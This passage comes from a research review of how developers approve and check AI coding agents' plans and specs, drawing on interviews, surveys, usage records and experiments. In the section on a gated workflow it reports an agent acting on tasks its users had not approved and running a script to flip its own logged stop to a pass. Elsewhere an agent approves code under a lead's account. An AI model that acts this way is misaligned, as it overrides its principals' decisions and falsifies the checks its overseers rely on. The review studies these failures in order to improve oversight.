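Still, three hours is a very large R. If the agent misreads one request in four, even a reader who catches every misreading would need each catch to save 12 hours to break even. The specification alone took 15 minutes, so each catch would need to save only one hour. Both trials date from the first months of Spec Kit, but people interviewed in 2026 had similar complaints about length.

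### Reading only the parts that state the goal

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, combined 21 interviews with 99 relevant posts and comments from Reddit. They looked for interviewees on LinkedIn, Reddit and GitHub, and did not pay them. Eight interviewees had built and released a tool for spec-driven development, and the other 13 used such tools or had a workflow of their own.

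Most of the tool users read specs only in part or left the review to other agents, for example by having a second model criticise the draft or look for gaps. Some of the tool makers and a few users read every spec in full. They typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and tech leads reviewed specs together, so the difference may depend as much on the workplace as on whether someone builds tools.

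Partial reading has a reasonable defence. One tool maker pointed out that some parts of a spec matter more than others. The problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria state what the person wants, and the rest is there for the agent. In the Scott Logic trial, the specification made up about a tenth of the text. A reviewer who spent the three hours reading all the text might well have had less attention left for that tenth.

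Most of the interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people may do better to focus on the criteria than to read code line by line, but say they can't show that checking criteria or tests prevented any defects. People who check the criteria may miss as many mistakes as anyone else and only worry less about them.

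In the mailing-list case, the defence works if the 90-day rule is an acceptance criterion, as in the Kiro example, because a selective reader would see it. If the criterion is only that the system removes inactive customers, and the rule is in a query in the design, the selective reader will miss it. Partial reading therefore depends on the agent having recognised its interpretation as a key decision. Most tool makers want to keep implementation detail out of specs, but most tool users routinely put it in, so a consequential rule may be surrounded by table names and library versions that make it harder to spot.

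Leaving the review to another agent is harder to defend. The second agent can find contradictions and gaps, but it has no more information than the first about what the retailer means by "inactive". Agarwal and colleagues argue that delegating the review removes the one point where a person decides what the system should do. Some of their interviewees insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation, since a single misunderstanding can otherwise reach the spec, the code and the tests. A separate reviewing agent is better than none, but if it starts from the finished spec, it works from the same misunderstanding.

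Group review brings in people who know different things. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing." If the shop's staff read the spec together, the colleague who sends out safety recalls might notice that it doesn't mention recalls. Meetings added little in the inspection experiments, but those inspectors had no stake in the system they were reading about. Agarwal and colleagues heard of such benefits from only a few organisations, and all-developer teams saw less change.

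### What people learn from the agent's draft

The same interviews contain evidence in favour of reviewing plans. Felder's interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request, and paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. That is the right priority for catching a misread request, and it makes a short review look less careless. However, one interviewee said their main blind spot was "whether the right context was set", which they could not easily judge from the plan.

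Some participants in Agarwal's study found that the draft showed them how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided. One tool maker reads each spec asking, "is that what I want?" Another said that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself". On Reddit, people valued the agent's clarifying questions for similar reasons. Reading the 90-day rule could show a retailer that they had never decided what "inactive" meant, even if the agent had guessed wrong.

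Developers didn't always know exactly what they wanted before work began. They kept refining their specs as the software took shape, and some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. A few found it a burden to put their intentions into words at all.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that specs help mainly because developers state their goals before handing over the work, and less because the agent has a document to follow. They propose testing this by having some people write a spec and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and the rest write none. If they are right, someone who skims an agent's draft and approves it would get little of the benefit, because they haven't stated their own goals.

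Planning can involve more work than approving a draft. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and their referrals, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. One developer questions the agent about its draft, asking, for example, "why do you think we need two classes?" Another, when the plan keeps missing the point, writes the crucial code and gives it to the agent as a guide. The developers do this partly to keep the agent close to what they want, and partly to save themselves reviews and repairs later.

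The developers had trouble knowing how much to spell out. One gave the example of asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent adds T to the route, but the developer needs a setting for how long the break lasts. Anyone who took that setting for granted would have thought the plan was complete. Another developer said that you "don't always know in advance" how much guidance an agent needs.

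### Developers who write the plan themselves

A person can avoid some of these problems by writing the first draft. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. All had at least three years' professional experience, and the researchers recruited 12 through their own networks. Of the 11 developers creating new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

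Most of these developers had already turned the request into a plan themselves, so the agent had no chance to misread the request while drafting one. A retailer who began with "remove everyone who has bought nothing for a year" would leave the agent far less to interpret. The agent could still misunderstand a detail, such as whether a refunded order counts as a purchase.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, and 50 of them mentioned driving the requirements and design themselves. The researchers had emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% responded. In the observed sessions, nine developers working within their expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. These findings are more reassuring than those from Felder's interviews. Another advantage is that the researchers saw this reviewing for themselves, although knowing they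 were being watched may have made the developers more careful than usual.

All of this took place between August and October 2025, and developers may have become less likely to write plans themselves since then. Among the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed between May and September 2026, agents drafted nearly all the specs, while people supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts. The two groups differ too much to establish a trend, but if there is one, more now depends on how well people read the drafts.

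*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 171 people who use coding agents. The researchers advertised it through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups and do not claim it is representative. In the survey, 83% said that a person should decide, alone or mostly, what a task must achieve to be acceptable. Only 54% said that a person should do all or most of the work of developing and criticising ideas in a spec or plan, and 31% wanted to share that work about equally with the agent.

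The survey asked who *should* do each task, so someone could sincerely answer that people should set the acceptance criteria and still approve 16 of them unread. One respondent described how this happens: they have to motivate themselves to read and judge the agent's code and ideas, the work soon becomes boring, and in the end they "just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

### Using the approved plan to check the work

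Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several of the developers they interviewed relied on the plan again after the agent had finished, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judging the output by how good the plan looked. One developer reads the plan, comments on anything they dislike, and pays little attention to the steps that follow: "I don't care what it does in between." Another has moved to a chain of approved documents that ends in tasks the model "can blindly follow".

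One of Felder's interviewees trusted plans less, warning that even a very tight plan doesn't guarantee the expected output. But if the plan misreads the request, an agent that follows it exactly will still do the wrong thing. If the retailer checks the deletion against the 90-day plan, the two will match, and the check won't reveal the mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe other shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and "they looked legit", but they admitted they could not judge Go code. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can check.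 One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues in meetings relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

These habits are riskier in combination. Some of Felder's interviewees relied on inspecting the result later, while several of Dhanorkar's judged the result by the plan. Either habit is defensible if the check it relies on is thorough. But if one person has both habits, or one colleague approves the plan and another reviews the code, they may be relying on a check that nobody has made. Tests may not fill the gap either. Nearly all of Agarwal's interviewees verified code through tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. In the mailing-list case, the agent's test passes with a customer who last logged in 91 days ago.

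## Records of approvals in real projects

Interviews capture only what developers notice and are willing to say about their own reviewing. Some companies and public projects also record what people approved. Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, published an early set of these records. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that Atlassian built into Jira for its own engineers.

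An engineer chose a Jira issue (a written work request) and the project it concerned. HULA listed the files that seemed relevant and, after the engineer checked the list, drafted a plan for changing each file. The engineer could edit the plan, ask for a new draft with extra instructions, or approve it. HULA then wrote the code, and the engineer decided whether to open a pull request, a request for colleagues to review a change before it is added to the main code.

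Atlassian made HULA available to 260 people in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. Over two months, engineers used it on 663 issues.

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the change | 56 | 59% |

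Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code, and most of the others failed after the engineer could see the code. Some engineers may have realised only then that the plan was based on a misreading of the issue. But in a survey, users complained mainly about code that worked incorrectly or was incomplete, which can happen even with a good plan.

The 82% is a share of issues, not drafts, so it includes plans that engineers had edited or sent back. Every issue on which the engineer stopped at the plan counts as not approved, so the data don't distinguish an engineer who forgot about the plan from one who found a serious mistake in it.

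All 109 engineers who answered the survey had used HULA to generate code, so each must have approved at least one plan. Yet only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue accurately. Many of the others were probably neutral, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe little outright disagreement about the plans. But some engineers seem to have approved plans they were not convinced by, perhaps because they would be the first to see the code.

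In a separate test without human input, HULA picked exactly the right files for only 15% of 369 completed Atlassian issues. In real use, engineers may have corrected the file lists, chosen easier issues or approved plans that named the wrong files. Reviewers had little in the issues to compare a plan with. Half of the issues in the test had 75 tokens (roughly 55 words) or fewer, and the researchers note that Atlassian's teams share much of their knowledge in meetings and chats.

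HULA ran on GPT-4, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Atlassian's later *Introducing HULA* reports a total of about 900 merged pull requests but repeats the 2024 figure for plan approvals. The company has since described a broader process in *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, in which people approve agent-drafted plans and other agents then compare each pull request with the original plan before a human reviews it. If an agent misread the task when drafting the plan, this comparison can't reveal the mistake.

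### Reading an approval rate

An approval rate can't reveal rubber-stamping by itself. Let b be the share of plans that are bad, c the share of bad plans that reviewers reject, and f the share of sound plans that they reject. Then:

> approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

If reviewers never reject a sound plan, f is 0 and the rate is 1 − bc. Atlassian's 82% then fits any b and c whose product is 0.18.

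| Bad plans (b) | Bad plans rejected (c) | Approval rate | Bad plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 82% | 15% |
| 60% | 30% | 82% | 51% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 88% |

Reviewers in the first row catch every bad plan, while those in the third miss most of them and approve more bad plans than good ones. Reviewers might also reject plans regardless of quality. If they rejected 18% of both the sound and the bad plans, the approval rate would be 82% whatever the value of b. Something close to this happened in the experiment by He and colleagues, where participants who could not edit the plans trusted flawed ones as often as sound ones.

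To estimate c, somebody would have to independently check a sample of approved and rejected plans to see which were bad. For misread requests, that means asking the requesters what they wanted. Atlassian's records don't include this.

### Usage figures from 2026

Figures for Claude Code suggest that users often reject plans. The website Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, a second-hand figure that it attributes to Anthropic's production data. *Inside Claude Code* recounts that Anthropic accidentally published a file in March 2026 that exposed the program's source code, and later confirmed the leak. A copy on a code-hosting site, Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, contains a programmer's comment about an experiment with shorter plans. For the two weeks to 2 March 2026, the comment gives a sample size of 26.3 million and a median plan length of 4,906 characters. Users rejected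 20% of plans under 2,000 characters, and the rate rose steadily with length to 50% for plans of 20,000 characters or more.

The comment doesn't define "reject", so the figure may include plans that users sent back for small additions. A user who revises one plan twice before accepting it might count as two rejections and one approval.

The rejection rate rises with plan length, which is some evidence that people don't simply approve long plans without reviewing them. But it rises slowly. If every 2,000 characters had the same independent 20% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 89% of plans with 20,000 characters. Long plans may contain fewer objectionable points per page, or people may read them less closely. Some users may also reject a plan because it is long.

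Hyrax infers from the 39% that developers read plans carefully but click through permission prompts for single commands, 97% of which they approve. The two rates can't show this, because plans probably contain something worth changing far more often than routine commands do. A direct test provides better evidence about commands than the approval rate. According to Hyrax, Anthropic tested 1,053 people with a dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) caught it. The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A similar test could measure how often people catch a plan based on a misread request.

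Other companies' data are less informative about approval. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that businesses could track how many of their developers use plan mode in the Copilot assistant, and how much they use it. Managers can see from these metrics whether plan mode is popular, but not whether anyone reads the plans.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to attribute each significant decision in the transcripts to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This suggests that people usually do more than accept goals the agent proposes. In the mailing-list case, though, the model would have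 to attribute the 90-day rule to either Claude or the user, and neither label would show whether the user had noticed the rule.

The same analysis measured success partly by signs such as passing tests and saved code changes, so a job that removed the wrong customers could count as a success if the transcript didn't show the mistake.

### Reviewers who see many agent changes

None of these figures tracks the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does, but it covers reviews of pull requests from coding agents, which contain finished code rather than plans. It compares the first and second halves of each person's reviews, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests in public projects during seven months of 2025.

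Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Many of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. The typical size of the pull requests didn't change, so reviewers were not just getting smaller ones. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone either. Between January and June 2025, their approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 31% to about 39%, while the rate for those written by people in the same projects fell from 38% to 29%.

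The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. However, the number of comments is a better measure of objections than of attention. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would find less to object to, so they would comment less and approve more. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably waiting.

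Other pull-request data are less worrying. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests drew more comments on average than people's at every stage of a project's life, and that the number of comments changed little in practical terms. That analysis follows projects rather than individual reviewers, so some reviewers could still be losing interest while new ones join. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the others.

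Even if habit explains the trend, its effect might be weaker or stronger for plans. A plan is easier to read than code, but a reviewer who expects to inspect the code later has less reason to read the plan carefully.

### Specs in public repositories

Besides their interviews, Agarwal and colleagues analysed specs in 266 active and popular public repositories, the shared folders in which projects keep their code and its history. Each repository used a known spec tool and had at least ten stars (a rough sign of popularity) and at least ten recorded changes to its specs. The sample contained 36,890 spec files.

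Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines of specs. Four out of five files had only one recorded version. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the records don't show how closely people read specs or whether they review them elsewhere. The figures therefore don't prove that nobody reads the specs agents write.

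In spec-driven development, approval usually happens inside the tool, before the file enters the repository. The repository would contain one file with one author and one version whether a retailer approved the first draft of the 90-day spec unread or read it, objected and had it rewritten twice before approving it. If colleagues went through the spec together in a meeting, the file's history would not record that either.

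Some of the figures also reflect how the tools store files. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, writes a new file for each change and archives it afterwards, so each file normally has one author and one version, no matter how many people read it.

In a wider set of 5,979 pull requests that included specs, 81.2% also changed code. Colleagues who reviewed those pull requests saw the spec alongside at least some of the code, so their comments show little about how people review a spec before the work begins.

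In the process that Anthropic's lesson on plan mode recommends, the approval log includes the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it, but that name can be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (2026), Adam Manji's study of a financial technology startup called Bashi AI, examined 263 merges made after the company began requiring approval from someone other than the author. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by the lead. These were approvals of code, but an agent with access to someone's account could leave the same kind of record for a plan.

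### A workflow with a gate at every stage

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, tracked approvals in much more detail, though only in their own work. They designed a workflow for Claude Code and used it for nine features in seven projects during September and October 2026. The features included a numerical solver, a test of a trading strategy, revisions of two technical books, and the paper itself. For five of the nine, every planned task was completed.

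The workflow has six stages. The agent first interviews the user and records a decision and the discarded alternatives. It then writes a spec, a plan and a list of tasks, carries out the tasks and archives the documents. The user has to approve each document in words before the next stage can start. A main agent gives each task to a helper, which may change only the files listed for that task. After each group of tasks, the main agent checks for undeclared changes and should stop if it finds any.

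Nearly all of these rules, including the one about approval, are instructions to the model, so the main agent has to judge whether a reply counts as consent. In one of the book projects, it misjudged a reply. It had asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and the authors replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list the authors had already approved.

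A second agent, assigned to review documents, pointed out that the authors had not approved the new tasks and that one of them would require the helper to make a decision. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and started them without asking the authors or requesting another review. The authors objected after the agent had replaced the figures, and ordered it to restore the originals.

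An approval button would have prevented this misunderstanding, because the agent could not have mistaken a vague sentence for approval. The case also shows that approving a list is little use if the agent can then add to it. The reviewing agent spotted the problem in time, but could report it only to the agent that had caused it.

Putting the figures back led to another failure. The main agent found undeclared changes in its check and logged a stop, but seconds later it ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. In all, the main agent flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work in four cases. Most of the flagged changes came from Abdo and Brom's own requests or from file-syncing software. The helpers mostly kept to their files, but without a comparison group, Abdo and Brom can't say whether the rules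 were the reason.

When the first project ended, the agent proposed eight lessons for the project's memory, a file to consult in later work, and presented them one at a time. The authors accepted three and refused five. In another project, they approved all the proposed lessons at once. This is what one would expect if approving things in bulk made people less critical, but it doesn't prove that, because the lessons in the two projects were different.

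Even careful logging didn't guarantee that anyone would read the log. In four tasks, the helper noted that two figures in a chapter were never mentioned in the text. The main agent copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and studied their own use of it. Claude Code analysed the records, many of which it had written, and helped write the paper. Separate agents reviewed the manuscript and found claims that the data didn't support, including the first account of the figures case. The corrected account is detailed enough to show how an approval can fail, but nine features are too few to show how often this happens.

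### Review by a second model

Practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that some developers let another model review their specs. In Abdo and Brom's records, a model reviewer checked each document against a fixed list of defects for its stage, somewhat like an inspector in the experiments on scenario-based reading. Its 111 surviving reports covered 20 documents and contained 508 findings, 75 of them serious enough to require a correction before the user saw the document.

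Only five reports were clean, although the reviewer had been told to expect a clean report most of the time. This could mean that the documents were poor or that the reviewer was fussy. The total of 508 findings can't show which, because nobody established how many were real defects or how many defects the reviewer missed. These are the defects cited at least five times in the 75 most serious findings.

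| Defect | Citations |
|---|---|
| Spec makes a technical claim without proof | 15 |
| Acceptance criterion is subjective | 11 |
| Nobody could run a task's check as written | 9 |
| Spec leaves out an earlier decision | 8 |
| One record contains two decisions | 7 |
| Spec makes a decision of its own | 6 |
| Plan contains a step without a check | 5 |
| Task leaves a decision to the helper | 5 |

These are useful things for a second model to check, and a tired person might well skip them. The 90-day rule would pass most of the checks because it is precise and easy to test, and it uses an existing database column.

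If the earlier record read only "remove inactive customers", the reviewer might catch the 90-day rule as a decision introduced in the spec. But if the agent had proposed 90 days during the interview and written it into the earlier record, the two documents would agree. The reviewer had much less to compare the earlier record with. Of its eight most serious findings about these earlier records, seven were that a record contained two decisions, and one was that a record contradicted the project's memory.

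Project memory can partly address this problem. If the shop had recorded that it uses the mailing list for safety recalls, a second model could flag that the spec ignores recalls. The model can't identify a wish that the shop has never expressed, although it could generate a question that prompts the shop to express it.

The second model may also adopt the first one's view of the work. The main agent was supposed to give the reviewer only the document's location and stage, but in 39 of 81 recorded cases it added text, such as summaries of earlier findings or claims that it had fixed them. Still, of 30 extra reviews that followed a report with no serious defect, six found a serious defect in the revised document. The earlier reviews may have missed these defects, or the revisions may have introduced them.

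A model can introduce errors when it corrects a spec. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, worked with specs of old programs that a company wants to replace. Their system generates questions about a program's behaviour, answers them from the spec alone, and compares the answers with the code. Where an answer doesn't match the code, a model revises the spec. An expert checked 30 of these revisions and found that five added an incorrect claim. A person who approved a spec before such a revision would not have seen the error.

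People may not agree on which of a model's findings are valid, either. Erata and colleagues asked five specialists to judge 24 findings about a credit-card program. On the 18 findings that all five felt able to decide, two specialists picked at random agreed 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

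Kappa was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement.

The specialists cast 34 of 35 votes for treating seven findings about data and the rules for handling it as genuine problems. On ten findings about screens and navigation, they split 24 to 24, with two abstentions, because they disagreed about which parts of the old interface the new system should keep, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the split. Five of the retailer's colleagues might split in the same way over whether the clean-up should spare people who browse every week but never buy, until the retailer tells them what the clean-up is for.

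## What happens to the approved document during execution

Suppose the retailer misses the mistake and approves the 90-day plan. The agent that carries out the deletion may never see the original request, and its tests may come from the same text as its code. Reviewers may compare the result with the plan instead of the request, and the retailer may start to think that 90 days without a login is what they wanted from the start. Each of these effects removes a chance to notice the mistake, and together they would make the plan the goal of the work. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and agents depart from approved plans more often than the idea of lock-in suggests.

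### What the executing agent receives

After a plan is approved in an ordinary Claude Code session, the same agent continues in the same conversation, with the retailer's request still above the plan. It could reread "remove inactive customers" at any point, though it has already misread that sentence once.

Users can change this. Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that adds an option to the approval screen to approve the plan and clear the planning context, which is the conversation that led to the plan. Clearing it is useful because a long search through a project's files uses up some of the limited text the model can work with. But the retailer's message is part of that conversation, so the agent would then presumably know the task only from the plan.

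The request can also get lost when the agent delegates work to a subagent. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, a subagent normally starts a fresh conversation, and the main agent can pass information to it only in the prompt that launches it. Anthropic advises developers to include any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs. In the mailing-list case, the prompt might be "Select all customers whose last login was more than 90 days ago and save the list." The subagent could do this perfectly without learning that the retailer had written "inactive". In Claude Code, the main agent can instead use a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including the request.

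Abdo and Brom deliberately withhold the conversation from each helper, which receives only its task and a fixed paragraph limiting it to the listed files. A helper should write down any problem it notices instead of fixing it, and stop if in doubt. But because it hasn't read the conversation, it can't report a conflict with the original request.

Agents sometimes work from the approved text alone, without the original request. The documentation can't show how many misreadings get through because of this. The number may be small, since an agent that still has the request will often misread it the same way again. Losing the request matters more when the work turns up something new. An agent that finds a third of the customers have no login date might reconsider what the request meant by "inactive", but only if it still has the request.

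### One misreading in the spec, the code and the tests

In spec-driven development, the agent usually writes both the code and the tests from the spec. The tests can then show that the code matches the spec, but not that the spec matches the request, which is why the test with the 91-day customer would pass.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the shared text costs. Suppose agents misread requests like this one a quarter of the time. If one agent wrote the code and another wrote the tests, each from the request alone and with independent mistakes, the chance that both were wrong would be:

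> 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

If both worked from one agent's spec, the chance would be 0.25. In practice, separate readings would help less than this, because two copies of the same model would often misread a vague word in the same way. Two people who write the code and the tests separately can also share a misunderstanding, especially if they work at the same desk.

This argument rests on how the documents depend on each other, not on a measured rate. The closest evidence concerns coding mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before giving it the next task. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests written by the projects'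 developers checked every step, but the agent never learned the results.

On average, ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, produced final code that passed every hidden test in 51% of the chains. In the first attempt at each chain, they completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures, and GPT-6 Astra's success rate on a request fell from 93.9% when no earlier request was failing to 69.1% when three or more were. Some of that drop occurred because mistakes clustered around difficult requests. But when agents handled the same requests on the developers' correct code, their failure rate was still 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on the unchecked code.

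The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. This fits the idea that tests written by the code's author share that author's blind spots. But the agents also broke features outside the request, which their tests for the new feature might never have covered.

Cuadron and Gupta note that their benchmark doesn't measure user intent, and a misread request would probably have different effects. Their agents struggled because broken code made the next request harder. The 90-day rule doesn't break any code. If the retailer later asks for a count of inactive customers, then for an email to win them back, a new agent would find a working definition of "inactive" in the project and reuse it. Both requests would succeed, but the woman who phones in an order every month would get the email.

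### Comparing the result with the plan

A reviewer who has the plan open can catch errors that aren't visible in the code alone. Anthropic's lesson on reviewing code with Claude gives an example from an insurance company's customer portal. The approved plan requires a panel on the page to store its data because an older system allows only 50 requests a second, but the code requests the data every time the panel appears. Claude spots the violation by reading the plan along with the code.

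In the lesson, Claude checks each change for bugs, security problems, and compliance with the spec, the plan and the design principles. People then consider whether the change achieves the plan's purpose and whether the risk is acceptable. The sample instructions for Claude don't include comparing the change with the file where the product owner first described what they wanted, so the 90-day deletion would pass.

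Anthropic's lesson on plan mode also suggests that teams measure how often the finished change still matches the stored plan. This is a reasonable measure of whether agents do what people approved. But if managers use it to measure quality, a team would score better if the agent made the wrong deletion as planned than if a programmer noticed the mistake halfway through and switched to purchases.

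These lessons are recommendations, so they don't show what reviewers usually do. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are better evidence that people judge results by the plan, because several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of the finished work. Neither source shows how many reviewers would have caught a misreading if they had reread the request first.

Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study described comparing specs with code mainly when a change was complete, and less as an ongoing practice. If that final comparison uses the wrong document, there may be no later one to catch the mistake.

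### Adopting the draft's goal

People can also come to agree with a draft because they have worked with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. People with the assistant argued for the side it favoured more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards were also closer to that side. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts on other public issues, and warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent the shifts.

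A plan could affect its reader in the same way. The retailer begins with a loose idea of customers who have drifted away, reads a plan that always uses "inactive" to mean 90 days without a login, adds a comment about backups, and ends up judging inactivity by logins. Afterwards, they might sincerely say the agent had understood them. If so, this would be the hardest kind of lock-in to detect, because the person who could have corrected the plan no longer disagrees with it.

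But the results of these experiments may not apply to plans. The participants were writing an argument, sentence by sentence, on a question with no right answer. A retailer mostly reads the plan, knows the business, and will hear from annoyed customers. That knowledge should make the retailer less likely to adopt a wrong rule. It would help less with technical choices, where the retailer may have had no opinion before the agent supplied one.

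The same change of mind can also be an improvement. Practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that a draft can show people what they hadn't yet decided. A retailer who first thought of purchases might read the plan and realise that someone who logs in every week to browse is worth keeping on the list. The retailer would then approve a better goal than the one they started with.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could recruit retailers who had made the same vague request, give each a draft that proposed 30, 90 or 180 days, let them revise it, and compare the rules they approved. If the drafts only helped people think, the approved rules should be similar in all three groups. If the retailers mostly kept whatever number they saw, the draft had set the goal. Asking them a month later about particular customers would show whether they still agreed with the rule they had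 approved.

### How closely agents follow a plan

All this assumes that an agent follows the plan it was given, but it may not. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported problems in real software projects. The plan had four phases: look through the code (N), write a test that reproduces the problem (R), patch the code (P), and validate the patch with tests (V). The researchers also tried removing the plan, dropping or adding a phase, changing the order of the phases, and repeating the plan every five steps.

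They scored how closely each run followed its plan by combining three measures:

> compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the share of planned phases that first appeared in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't contain. An agent that looks through the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases, so its coverage and order are both 0.5. With a fidelity of 1, its compliance is about 0.63. An agent that does all four phases but writes the test before looking through the code scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is about 0.91.

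The four models deviated from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. The two DeepSeek models often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproducing test on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like a sensible adjustment than a failure to follow instructions. When Liu and colleagues moved the reproducing test after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote it before the patch.

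Agents solved more problems with the standard plan than with no plan, and reminding them of it every few steps improved results further. Overall, plans with a missing phase did worse than no plan at all. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 made malformed tool calls in 349 cases and many of its runs ended early, so part of that gap has little to do with bad advice.

In some cases, following the plan led the agent away from the right answer. The plan required a test that reproduced the problem, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the code without success. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the problem. This is a small version of lock-in, since the agent was working to the standard set by a mistaken test. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may simply have seen those fixes during training.

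The results show that agents treat a plan's steps as advice, at least when the plan is a general procedure in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). No user had approved these plans, and they described how to work rather than what result to produce. An agent could skip a phase of the mailing-list plan and still delete everyone who hadn't logged in for 90 days. The finding that an incomplete plan can be worse than none therefore doesn't show what happens when a complete plan has the wrong goal. The models were also small or old by current standards.

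Felder and colleagues studied something closer to the mailing-list case. After the Waypoint trial, they had agents carry out all 32 plans the developers had accepted, without further human help. Every result passed the tests of what the tickets required. The researchers then traced 51 commitments, which were additions or corrections requested by developers and included in the accepted plans. They counted a commitment as followed if the code, the tests or the agent's recorded actions showed that the agent had fulfilled it.

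| Type of plan | Commitments | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| Ordinary plan mode | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 51 | 42 | 9 |

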